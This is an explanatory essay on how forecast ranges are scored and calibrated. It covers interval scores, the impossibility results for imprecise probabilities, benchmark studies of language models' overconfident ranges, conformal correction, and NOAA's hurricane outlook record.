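Suppose Montreal's population in 2027 turns out to be 5.00 million, an invented and unlikely figure. GPT-5.1's range of 4.52 to 4.96 million is 0.44 million wide and misses by 0.04 million. A rival's range of 4.40 to 5.10 million is 0.70 million wide and contains the figure.

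| Coverage level | Cost per unit of miss | GPT-5.1's range | Rival's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 69% | 6.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.24 | 0.70 |

The two ranges score the same when 0.44 + 0.08/α = 0.70, which gives an α of about 0.31 and a level of about 69%. GPT-5.1's range scores better below that level, and the rival's scores better above it. Since GPT-5.1 gave no level, we can't tell which range scored better. Its developer could choose 50% afterwards to claim a success, and a critic could choose 90% to claim a failure.

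For some other outcomes, the level wouldn't affect which range wins. If the figure were 4.70 million, both ranges would contain it and the narrower one would win. If it were 5.20 million, both would miss and the rival's range would win because it came closer. The level matters when the narrow range misses and the wide one contains the figure.

That was also the situation in the United Nations experiment, where people preferred "140–150" to "50–300" although the organization had 159 members. The narrow range scores 10 + 18/α and the wide one 250, so they tie at an α of 0.075, which is a level of 92.5%. The narrow range has the better (lower) score at every level below that. At 90% it scores 190, but at 95% it scores 370. The popular choice was therefore defensible at most levels that anyone would ask for. But a person who knew little about the United Nations shouldn't necessarily have said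 "140–150", because their best expected score would still come from their own quantiles, however far apart those were.

### A level doesn't pin down the range

A "90% range" can leave a 5% chance below it and 5% above, or 1% below and 9% above, or nothing below and 10% above. The interval score assumes the chances are equal, but the forecaster may have meant a different split. Askanazi and colleagues consider a researcher who has two long records of ranges and knows their intended coverage, but not which quantiles the endpoints represent. They conclude that ranking the two records is difficult and "perhaps unsolvable".

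Their example is a quantity between 0 and 1 that is usually close to zero. One forecaster gives the shortest range with a 75% chance of containing it, which runs from 0 to 0.13. Another aims for equal chances of a miss on each side but sets both ends slightly too high, giving a range 0.19 wide with a 70% chance of containing the quantity. The second range is wider and misses more often, yet it has the better expected score, 0.26 against 0.29, because the interval score favors equal chances of a miss on each side over the shortest range.

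Perhaps some other score could reward the shortest range. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that for broad classes of beliefs no such score exists. One of their examples, with the level set at 90%, shows why. Consider two scenarios:

- In the first, a quantity has a 90% chance of lying between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and a 10% chance of lying between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 1.
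- In the second, the 90% is spread evenly between 0 and 2 instead, so the shortest range is 0 to 2.

Now take a forecaster who is nearly sure of the first scenario but gives the second a one-in-a-million chance. The range from 0 to 1 now holds very slightly less than 90%, and the forecaster has to go all the way to 2 to make up the difference. A tiny change of belief has doubled the correct answer. Expected scores can't jump in that way. If "0 to 1" scores better than "0 to 2" under the first scenario, it will still score better after a small enough change of belief, when it is no longer the right answer. (The question remains open for some common families of beliefs, including mixtures of normal distributions.)

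A related result shows that if we ask for *any* range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the truth, no score can make all the correct answers, and only those, the best ones to give. The request therefore has to say which 90% range we want, for example by asking for a value with a 5% chance of being too high and one with a 5% chance of being too low. When the forecaster's beliefs are symmetric with a single peak, this is also the shortest 90% range. Beliefs about population may come close to that shape, but beliefs about costs and delays often don't.

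Someone who doesn't want to name a probability can fix the width instead. Brehmer and Gneiting show that if we ask for the range of a given width that is most likely to contain the truth, counting hits is a proper way to score the answers, and essentially the only one. For example, we could ask several models for the 200,000-wide range most likely to contain Montreal's population. Asking many such questions would show which model's ranges contain the truth more often, but not whether any model can predict how often its ranges will.

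When the quantity being forecast is a small whole number, ranges with different chances of containing it can also have the same expected score. Suppose a count has a 10% chance of being 0, 40% of being 1, 40% of being 2 and 10% of being 3. At the 80% level, the ranges 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 all have the same expected score, although their chances of containing the count run from 80% to 100%. A perfect forecaster can therefore have observed coverage well above the stated level.

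### What coverage and average width can hide

The interval score combines width and misses, but reporting observed coverage and average width side by side may not be enough to replace it. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a quantity whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and compared three ways of giving 95% ranges for it, with 100,000 forecasts each.

| How the ends were chosen | Observed coverage | Average width | Average score |
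|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest possible average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Anyone who looked only at coverage and width would choose the third method. Its average range is narrow because it shrinks the range to a single point when the next value is hardest to predict, then makes up the lost coverage at easier times. Its users would therefore see the most precise-looking forecasts when they should trust them least. The first method gets the best interval score because the third method's misses come in volatile periods, when misses tend to be large.

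A single average still doesn't tell us why a forecaster did badly. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, split it into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score you would get by using the best single range for every case. The other two parts come from recalibrating the forecasts against the record of outcomes, which replaces each range with the one the forecaster's own information would have justified. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated ranges improve on the single range. Miscalibration is how much worse the original ranges scored than the recalibrated ones. The recalibration assumes only that higher ranges tend to go with higher outcomes.

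They tested this on 1,000 simulated 90% ranges from each of several forecasters, including the ideal and "climatological" ones. The ideal forecaster scored 4.23 and the climatological one 5.92. Nearly all of the difference was discrimination, as it should be for two calibrated forecasters. They also tested an "unfocused" forecaster, whose errors in opposite directions cancel out over a long record. Its ranges covered 89% of outcomes, slightly closer to 90% than the ideal forecaster's 88% in the same run, so a coverage check would not have revealed a problem. Its score was worse than the ideal forecaster's, at 4.56, and part of the loss was miscalibration. This relates to the weakness in Hamill's example of the three students.

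Allen and colleagues also examined eight prediction methods on three real data sets. All the methods had close to 90% coverage, but all showed some miscalibration. On the Tennessee school achievement data, most scored worse than a single fixed range would have, though that range was chosen with hindsight. Their analysis typically needs about 500 forecasts, and the Tennessee set had only 433. For a chatbot with a few dozen resolved forecasts, we would have to rely on the total score alone.

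### Scoring several levels at once

If the verdict on a range can turn on the level, one remedy is to ask for ranges at several levels and score them all. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 ranges, with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score that the hub adopted. For K ranges it is

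[ |x − m|/2 + Σ (αₖ/2) × Sₖ ] / (K + 1/2),

where x is the true value, m is the median and Sₖ is the interval score of range k. Multiplying by αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in the penalty, so a unit of distance outside a range counts the same at every level, while width counts for more at the lower levels. With many evenly spaced levels, the result approaches a standard score for a complete probability distribution, the continuous ranked probability score.

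Two forecasters estimate Montreal's population, and both give a median of 4.74 million and a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The first calls it a 90% range and adds a 50% range of 4.65 to 4.83 million. The second calls it a 50% range and adds a 90% range of 4.20 to 5.28 million. If the population is 5.00 million, the first scores 0.163 and the second 0.134, so the more cautious forecaster wins with the lower score. If it is 4.70 million, the first scores 0.035 and the second 0.074, so the first wins. The score ranks them in both cases, and nobody has to decide after the event whether the shared range meant 50% or 90%.

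The remedy is partial because someone still has to choose the weights and the type of score, and two proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count, one centered on 60 with a wide spread and one centered on 80 with a narrower spread. When the count is 190, the second forecast gets the better (lower) weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its ranges lie closer to the outcome. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome.

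More importantly, the forecaster still has to supply the levels. Askanazi and colleagues would replace ranges with complete probability distributions, which are more informative and easier to compare. That makes sense for a forecasting competition, but in a conversation most readers would probably accept no more than two ranges with their levels.

### When the range is on a probability

Forecasters also put ranges on probabilities, as in "a 20 to 40% chance of rain". Unlike the Montreal range, this one can't be scored against a true value, because the outcome shows only whether it rained, not what the chance of rain was. Using the interval score with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain would reward uninformative ranges. At the 90% level, someone who thinks the chance is 30% and says "20 to 40%" would expect a score of 6.6, whereas "0 to 100%" always gets the better score of 1. Forecasters would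 soon learn to say "0 to 100%" about nearly everything.

Checking ranges against a long record is a weak test. If it rains on 60% of the days with a "20 to 40%" forecast, the range is in the wrong place. If it rains on 30% of those days, the record fits the forecasts, but it would fit "0 to 100%" equally well, so the test doesn't reward a forecaster for giving a narrower range.

One might hope for a cleverer score that makes it best to say "20 to 40%" if and only if that is what one believes. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that there is no such score. The Brier score illustrates the problem. A forecast of 30% costs 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Suppose we decide that "20 to 40%" should also cost 0.49 if it rains, and now have to set its cost for a dry day:

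- If it costs more than 0.09, everyone should say "30%" instead, since that is never worse and sometimes better.
- If it costs less than 0.09, a person who believes exactly 30% should say "20 to 40%", which is dishonest.
- If it costs exactly 0.09, the score gives no reason to prefer either statement.

Choosing a different cost for rain doesn't help, because some other single probability will have that cost and the argument repeats itself.

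The philosopher Jim Joyce has argued both that degrees of belief are rational because of their accuracy and that a belief can be a set of probabilities instead of one number. *Scoring imprecise credences*, by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, uses a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two claims can't both be true.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues look for a way around this result. They keep an ordinary proper score for single probabilities but ask which forecasts the person would find acceptable under it. If the person accepts exactly those forecasts that are best for at least one probability in their set, the answers reproduce the set. Someone who believes "20 to 40%" will then accept every number from 20% to 40% and nothing else. But a person who always guards against the worst case will accept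 only one forecast, which under the Brier score is the point in the range nearest to 50%. This person would say "40%", which doesn't reveal the range. The method therefore depends on how people choose when their beliefs don't determine a single best forecast, and on whether they truthfully list the forecasts they find acceptable.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to that same indecision. With a set of probabilities, one report can look better than another under some of them and worse under others, so no report is clearly best. In their solution, the person who will use the forecast tells the forecaster how they will turn the range into a decision. If the user always takes the midpoint, "20 to 40%" and "30%" lead to the same action, and the forecaster gains nothing by giving the range. The user therefore reveals only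 the probabilities of using various rules, then draws one at random. For example, if the user might act on either the lower or the upper end, the forecaster has to take care over both. Singh and colleagues show that such random scores can make the true range the best report. This is an advance on incentives, but it requires an agreement between forecaster and user that an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't have, and it doesn't make the probability observable afterwards.

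Many people who say "20 to 40%" probably don't hold a set of probabilities, and some other readings of the range are easier to test. A forecaster may have a single number in mind and report the band that contains it, as weather services do with "chance of rain: 10–20%". Mitchell and Ferro show in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that proper scores exist for this case. Applying the Brier score to the midpoint of the band is simpler, but it is proper only if all the bands are equally wide. Suppose the bands are 0–10% and 10–50%, with midpoints of 5% and 30%. A forecaster who believes 15% would get a better expected score by choosing 0–10%, which doesn't contain its belief, because 15% is closer to 5% than to 30%.

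The range may also refer to a frequency, such as the share of patients who will recover with a new treatment. A large enough trial would measure that share almost exactly, and we could then apply the interval score as usual. Or the range may span the forecasts of several experts or models, in which case we can score each forecast separately.

The range could also describe how far the estimate might move with more research. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, gives two questions a person might answer with 50%: whether a coin will land heads, and whether it is before noon in a place they have never heard of. A few seconds of searching would push the second estimate close to 0 or 100%, but no amount would change the first much. The essay recommends giving a precise number along with its resilience, meaning how well it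 would hold up under further research. For example, someone might give a 12% chance of famine and add that five more hours of research would probably move the estimate by 6 points.

For a single bet on the famine, only the 12% matters. The reader can use the expected movement to decide whether more research is worth doing. We can also check it. If "20 to 40%" is a 90% range for what the forecaster will think after another day's work, we can treat the revised estimate as the true value and apply the interval score again. A forecaster could cheat by refusing to change its mind. The essay's other suggestion avoids this by asking for a range on someone else's estimate, such as the median forecast of a group of people with excellent track records.

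## How often language models' ranges contain the truth

Calculating the interval score requires ranges with a stated confidence level and a record of outcomes. Researchers have been collecting both for language models since late 2025. QuantSightBench, the April 2026 test that includes the Montreal example, covers quantities in the news. Qin and Andriushchenko wrote 1,000 questions with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026, and gave them to 11 models whose training data ended before then. One question was about the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, which came to 117.6 million ounces. The models had to give a lower value, a median and an upper value, normally for a 90% range.

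The test has three settings. In the first, the model gets only the question. In the second, it also gets some background information. In the third, it can search about 320,000 news articles any number of times before answering.

With search, none of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Chance can't explain the shortfall, because a model whose ranges had a 90% chance of containing the truth would almost never score below 87% on 1,000 independent questions. Background and search generally raised coverage, especially for the weaker models. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with 76% to 78% coverage from the background alone and 74.6% with search.

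The true shortfall on forecasts may be larger, because some of the questions seem to test research more than prediction. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer by recall. But one of their three printed examples asks for the annual climate finance that rich countries have pledged by 2035, and those countries had agreed on $300 billion in November 2024. A model that finds the right article can give a very narrow range that is sure to contain the answer.

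Coverage was about 86% on questions where the model searched once and 65% where it searched five times, probably because it searched more on harder questions. Coverage was also lower for larger answers, with most models above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 and below 65% for answers above 100,000. The comparison by answer size is a little unfair to the models because it sorts questions by outcome. Answers that turned out surprisingly large collect in the top group, where even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss more often.

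### A score for quantities of very different sizes

The ordinary interval score is in the units of the quantity, so a question about a national budget would swamp one about goals in a football match. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the two ends and the true value before scoring:

score = (ln u − ln l) + (2/α) × (distance outside the range, in logarithms).

GPT-5.1's range for Montreal, 4.52 to 4.96 million, has a width of ln(4.96/4.52), or 0.093. If the population were 5.00 million, the miss would add 20 × ln(5.00/4.96), or 0.161, at the 90% level. A range of 4,520 to 4,960 for a town of 5,000 would get the same score. The score is still proper because taking logarithms keeps the possible values in the same order, so a lower end with a 5% chance of being too high still has that chance on the log scale.

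The log score can't handle zero or negative numbers, so it doesn't suit a budget balance. It also gives "1 to 100 deaths" the same width as "1,000 to 100,000 deaths". It penalizes large misses heavily, adding 13.9 points for a miss by a factor of two at the 90% level. Qin and Andriushchenko take the poor score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as a sign that its ranges were wide, but a few distant misses could produce the same score.

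### Ranges with no stated level

In the experiment most relevant to ordinary chatbot answers, Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% figure from the prompt and tested GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both with search.

| Model | Level in the prompt | Observed coverage | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 68.2% | 11.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% | 7.32 |
| Opus 4.6 | none | 67.0% | 10.71 |
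| Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.6% | 7.00 |

The paper concludes that models give narrower and "less calibrated" ranges when no confidence level is stated. The coverage figures can't show that the unlabelled ranges were less calibrated, because they had no stated level to miss. If GPT-5.4 meant them to contain the truth about two times in three, they were almost perfectly calibrated. Only the labelled ranges demonstrably failed, missing their stated level by about 15 percentage points.

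The score comparison has a similar problem. Qin and Andriushchenko don't give the level they used to score the unlabelled ranges, but they say that all evaluations use 90% unless otherwise specified, and they compare the two scores directly. They almost certainly scored the unlabelled ranges as 90% ranges. At that level, each unit by which a range misses the truth adds as much to the score as 20 units of width, compared with only 6.25 at the 68% level. This unfairly penalises a narrower range that was never meant to contain the truth 90% of the time.

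Whether GPT-5.4's unlabelled ranges would beat its labelled ones at a fairer level depends on how much wider the labelled ranges are. Let D be the average difference in width, in logarithms. The unlabelled ranges scored 4.12 worse despite being narrower, so their penalty for misses must have been larger by 4.12 + D. At the 50% level, the penalty for misses is a fifth as large, so the unlabelled ranges come out ahead only if (4.12 + D)/5 is less than D. That requires D to be above 1.03, so the ratio of the upper end to the lower end would typically have to be more than 2.8 times as large in the labelled ranges. At the 68% level, it would have to be more than 6.5 times as large.

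The coverage figures suggest a much smaller difference. If errors on the log scale followed a normal distribution, raising coverage from 68% to 75% would take ranges only about 16% wider on that scale, while raising it to 90% would take ranges 65% wider. The 16% increase would turn a range of 100 to 1,000 into one of about 83 to 1,200. With a difference that small, the labelled ranges would probably have the better score at any level.

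So the unlabelled ranges probably were worse, but their slightly narrower width can't be the main reason. The gap might instead come mostly from a few enormous misses. If a model answers in thousands when the answer should be in single units, it misses by a factor of about 1,000, which adds 138 points to the score for that question. Thirty such mistakes in 1,000 questions would account for the gap. Average widths and median scores for the two prompts would show whether something like this happened.

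In the experiment, the implied level was roughly two in three for these two models on these questions, higher than the 55% for people who answered as if to a friend. Applying the two-in-three figure to GPT-5.1's "plausible range" for Montreal would be risky. GPT-5.1 wasn't in the experiment, and the prompt without a level still asked for a prediction interval and told the model it was a "calibrated forecasting assistant". Ranges that a chatbot offers without being asked could have a different implied level, which nobody has measured here.

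In the same experiment, the models' 90% ranges differed little from the ranges they gave by default. Specifying the 90% level raised coverage by only about 7 points. In another part of the study, three models widened their ranges as the requested level rose from 80% to 90% to 95%, but their coverage fell further below the requested level each time.

### Does a model see only part of its own uncertainty?

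In FermiEval, a test from October 2025, requesting a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often models' ranges contained the answer. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for small models that newer ones have since replaced, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 500 test questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. Answers are powers of ten, and the models gave a lower and an upper power. Their "99%" ranges contained the listed answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

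Errors in the answer key may account for some of the misses. The listed answer for the pennies is 10¹³, but Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometers and a penny is 1.9 centimeters across, so the true number is around 3 × 10¹⁴. If even a few percent of the listed answers are this wrong, an honest and well-informed model could fall short of 99%. But errors in the key are unlikely to explain a shortfall of 34 points.

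Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it each time it responds. They call this the perception tunnel. The slice contains a fixed share of the distribution, β, and its position varies at random. The model then gives a range that covers the requested share of the slice, as if the slice were the whole distribution. If β is 0.65, a "99%" range covers 0.99 × 0.65, or 64%, of the full distribution, and a "90%" range covers 58.5%. Coverage would therefore level off at about 65%, whatever confidence level the user requested.

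The hypothesis fits the plateau, but it was devised to do so. Lower confidence levels would test it better, since FermiEval covered only 90% and above. If the hypothesis holds with a β of 0.65, "50%" ranges should contain the truth about 33% of the time. If models instead give ranges of a habitual width, as people seem to, coverage would stay near 60%.

Asking the model the same question many times would also test the hypothesis. With a β of 0.65, the lower ends of the "90%" ranges should be scattered between the 3rd and 38th percentiles of the model's full distribution, and the upper ends between the 62nd and 97th. Epstein and colleagues prove that the range from the 5% quantile of all the lower ends to the 95% quantile of all the upper ends would then match the model's real 90% range. They don't report running this test. If the ranges barely changed from one attempt to the next, that would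 be evidence against the hypothesis. If the ranges varied but the combined range still missed the truth too often, the model's full distribution would be wrong as well.

This variation also means that someone could defend any narrow range as faithful by claiming that the model's belief was that narrow on that occasion. Epstein and colleagues want the range to reflect the average of the beliefs the model would have across repeated attempts, an approach that resembles the resampling Yona and colleagues use.

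There is some direct evidence that GPT-4o mini's stated ranges left out uncertainty that was present in its probabilities. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. Epstein and colleagues asked the model for only the power of ten of each answer, then built ranges from the probabilities it assigned. These ranges contained the answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, though some of the improvement may come from an adjustment they fitted on separate training questions. At the 90% level, the new ranges had a worse interval score than the stated ones, 33.3 against 27.9, because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage. At 95% and 99%, they scored better.

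### Newer models and other kinds of question

Researchers have also tested ranges on several other kinds of question. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) had 12 models analyze simulated data and estimate causal effects. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes business forecasts by AI agents, and *Predictive Credit* (2026) includes forecasts of machine-learning experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) asked six models to predict the results of economic studies from plans the researchers registered in advance.

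| Test | Date | Stated level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | April 2026 | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort |
| Leban and colleagues | July 2026, updated in October | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |
| *Argo-Bench* | October 2026 | 80% | 45% |
| *Predictive Credit* | October 2026 | 80% | 46% to 54%, depending on the information provided |
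| Vivalt | November 2026 | 80% | 65% for GPT-5.1, 75% to 83% for five newer models |

Vivalt's result shows that language models can give ranges with roughly the right coverage. The five newer models were Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The task may have made calibration easier, though. Most of the effects were small, so a forecaster who knew only how such results usually turn out could have given ranges with decent coverage. The prompt also told the models to allow for sampling variability as well as uncertainty about the effect itself. But the models weren't just repeating one typical range, because their wider ranges went with effects that were harder to predict. (The full sample has 1,459 questions but only 36 papers, and GPT-6 Astra's has 21. Results within a paper tend to go wrong together, so the coverage figures are less certain than the number of questions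 suggests.)

GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the truth about as often as stated on economic studies, but about 49 percentage points less often than stated on the causal effects in CausalDS. A coverage rate therefore describes one model on one type of question. If a model's 80% ranges were reliable for economic trials, that is little evidence about its 95% ranges for a data analysis.

Leban and colleagues found that in 72% of misses, the estimate was close to the true effect but the range was too short, typically by a factor of 2.7. Coverage was 79% when the models had clean data and 29% when important variables were available mainly through very noisy measurements. The models usually calculated their ranges with standard statistical methods, and they used much the same methods when they succeeded. These methods allow for chance variation in the sample, but the range will be too narrow if the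 analyst leaves out the uncertainty from reconstructing a badly measured variable. The "95%" then comes from a formula and holds only under that formula's assumptions, so it shouldn't be read as the model's own estimate of how often it will be right.

Wider ranges didn't always help much. In one comparison in *Predictive Credit*, the average width of ranges for accuracy doubled, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59% to 61%. A few extremely wide ranges could have raised the average without adding much coverage. On one Argo-Bench task, 46 of 47 ranges contained the outcome. But the median range was nearly three times as wide as the one in the finance department's own plan, so a company might reasonably have preferred the plan.

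More reasoning has had mixed effects on coverage. In QuantSightBench, Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent improvement, though some models declined harder questions at low effort, which complicates the comparison. The choice of model mattered more. Opus 4.5's "95%" ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, and those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 10%. Coverage may be this low partly because the models know less than their ranges imply. *OpenEstimate* (2025), an earlier test of six models, found that their stated distributions were about as informative as five observations from the underlying data.

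### Correcting ranges with past outcomes

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, the usual way to widen them is conformal prediction, which uses the model's past errors. The ten ranges for invented towns, which had 70% coverage at a stated level of 90%, show how it works. All figures are in thousands of people.

1. For each town, measure how far the true population lies outside the range. If it lies inside, take the distance to the nearer end and put a minus sign in front. In order, the ten results are −8, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 3, 3 and 4.
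2. Choose a target level, here 90%, and multiply it by one more than the number of towns. This gives 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10.
3. Take the tenth-smallest result, which is 4.
4. Move both ends of every new range outward by 4. A forecast of 80 to 95 becomes 76 to 99.

To see why this works, suppose the next town is similar enough to the first ten that any ordering of the 11 results is equally likely. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new result then has a one-in-11 chance of being the largest. In every other case it is no larger than 4, so the widened range contains the truth. The chance of success is therefore 10 in 11, or about 91%. In general, as Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, coverage will be at least the target and at most 1/(n + 1) above it, where n is the number of past questions. (The upper limit assumes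 that there are no ties.)

The calculation can also narrow ranges. With a target of 50%, the sixth-smallest result is −2, so each end of a new range would move inward by 2. Because the calculation never uses the model's own stated level, it would work equally well on "plausible ranges" with no level attached, as long as someone had recorded the outcomes. The level on the corrected range comes from whoever chose the target and collected the record, so the range can be calibrated without reflecting the model's own uncertainty.

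Higher confidence levels require more past questions. With only ten towns, a 95% range would require the eleventh-smallest of ten results, which doesn't exist. The method needs at least 19 past questions for a 95% range and 99 for a 99% range. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject when correcting 95% ranges, which is four too few.

The correction worked well on the questions in both studies that tried it. In FermiEval, coverage at the 99% level rose to about 99%, and the average interval score improved by 59%. Hobor and colleagues got coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. Their questions involved very different units, so they scaled the correction to the width of each original range. They describe the corrected ranges as two to five times wider, but their formula extends the range by that many full widths on each side of the estimate.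 A user who wants 95% coverage therefore has to accept ranges 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals.

The guarantee applies to an average over questions. If nine questions in ten are easy and the tenth is hard, the corrected ranges could contain the truth on every easy question, miss it on every hard one, and still have 90% coverage. Someone who asks only hard questions would get no benefit from the guarantee. The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of past outcomes. With only ten towns, the correction will leave true coverage below 80% about one time in nine, because those ten happened to be easy to predict.

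The guarantee also doesn't carry over when conditions change. *Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026), which doesn't test language models, applied conformal correction to forecasts of university intake. Ranges calibrated on 2024 data had 89.3% coverage, close to their 90% target. In 2025, after the rules changed, coverage fell to 74.6%. The ranges had become 22% narrower because the previous year's figures made admissions look unusually predictable, while the average error rose by 63%.

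Changing how a language model runs can make its corrected ranges contain the truth less often than they should. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the correction produces a set of options instead of a range. With a 70% target, the sets for the small model Qwen2.5-7B contained the right answer almost exactly 70% of the time when the researchers calibrated and tested it under the same settings, but only about 62% in the worst case when the settings differed. A developer who updates or compresses a model would need a new record of outcomes before claiming the same coverage for its ranges.

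## Agencies that publish ranges with a fixed coverage level

Some public agencies have for decades published ranges and stated how often those ranges should contain the truth. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) forecasts each Atlantic hurricane season, and its National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the predicted path of each storm. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives the US Congress ranges for economic growth. In 1996, the Bank of England introduced charts that show a fan of probabilities around its forecasts. The three American sets of ranges are meant to contain the truth about 70% or two-thirds of the time, well below the 90% or 95% that researchers usually request from language models.

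### Seven seasons in ten

In August 2026, NOAA (2026) predicted 7 to 13 named storms for the Atlantic season, including 2 to 6 hurricanes, up to 2 of them major. It gave each range a 70% probability. NOAA calls these "likely" ranges and explains in the same document that activity should fall within them in 7 out of 10 seasons with similar conditions and uncertainties. It adds that they don't cover everything that has happened in similar years. NOAA's May press release, *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026), expressed the probability as "70% confidence in these ranges".

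Each range has its own 70% chance of being right, but readers could take the shorter wording to mean a 70% chance that all three are right. The chance that all three are right could be as low as 10%, depending on how often the ranges miss together. The season had 10 named storms and one hurricane, a major one, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The ranges for named storms and major hurricanes were right, but the hurricane range was too high in both May, when it was 3 to 6, and August.

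NOAA's forecasters set the widths of their ranges partly by judgment, combining statistical tools, climate models and the record of similar seasons. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that suppresses Atlantic hurricanes, was under way in 2026. Past strong El Niño seasons had 6 to 11 named storms and 2 to 4 hurricanes, and the August ranges were close to those figures but somewhat wider. NOAA's *2025 Seasonal Hurricane Outlook* (2025) shows each model's prediction as an average plus or minus one standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, that range covers 68% of outcomes, which may be why NOAA chose 70% coverage.

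### What 24 seasons can show

*NOAA's hurricane outlook misses one way* (Olson, 2026) reports that the number of named storms fell within NOAA's May range in 14 of the 23 seasons from 2003 to 2025. Including 2026, the total is 15 of 24, or 62.5%. The table shows eight of those seasons with interval scores at the 70% level, where each storm outside the range adds as much to the score as 6.7 storms of width.

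| Season | May range | Named storms | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12–15 | 28 | 90 |
| 2006 | 13–16 | 10 | 23 |
| 2010 | 14–23 | 19 | 9 |
| 2017 | 11–17 | 17 | 6 |
| 2020 | 13–19 | 30 | 79 |
| 2024 | 17–25 | 18 | 8 |
| 2025 | 13–19 | 13 | 6 |
| 2026 | 8–14 | 10 | 6 |

An observed coverage of 62.5% is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 70%. A forecaster whose ranges each had a 70% chance of containing the count would do this badly or worse about 27% of the time, and one whose ranges had only a 50% chance would do this well or better 15% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, the record is compatible with any true rate from about 41% to 81%. One more storm in 2017 and one fewer in 2025 would have cut the observed coverage to 54%, because in both years the count landed exactly on an end of the range.

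A proper test would take about 136 seasons if we want an 80% chance of catching a forecaster whose true coverage rate is 60% and accept a 5% chance of wrongly faulting one whose rate is 70%. Counting from 2003, the test would end in the late 2130s.

Short runs of success prove even less. NOAA had all three storm ranges right for three years in a row before 2017, according to Time (2018). If the three ranges always succeeded or failed together, an honest 70% forecaster would have a 34% chance of getting any given three years right. If they were independent, the chance would be 4%. (A forecaster whose 70% ranges were right every year for decades would be giving ranges that were too wide.)

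In eight of the nine misses, the season was busier than the range allowed. If misses were equally likely on either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But NOAA promises only that 70% of outcomes will fall inside the range, and doesn't promise that the rest will be split evenly between the two sides. Storm counts can go far above normal but never below zero, so the narrowest range with 70% coverage would miss more often on the high side.

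The midpoints of NOAA's ranges can also be checked for bias. In the table from NOAA's *Seasonal Forecasts Verification*, the midpoint of the May range was too low by an average of 2.5 named storms from 2001 to 2024, or 1.4 without the extreme seasons of 2005 and 2020. For hurricanes, the average error was only about a third of a storm. NOAA forecasters Blake, Pasch and Bell had already reported in *Verification of 12 years of NOAA seasonal hurricane forecasts* that the named-storm forecasts were too low on average up to 2009. The bias persisted, from an average of 2.3 storms too low in 2001 to 2009 to 2.6 too low in 2010 to 2024.

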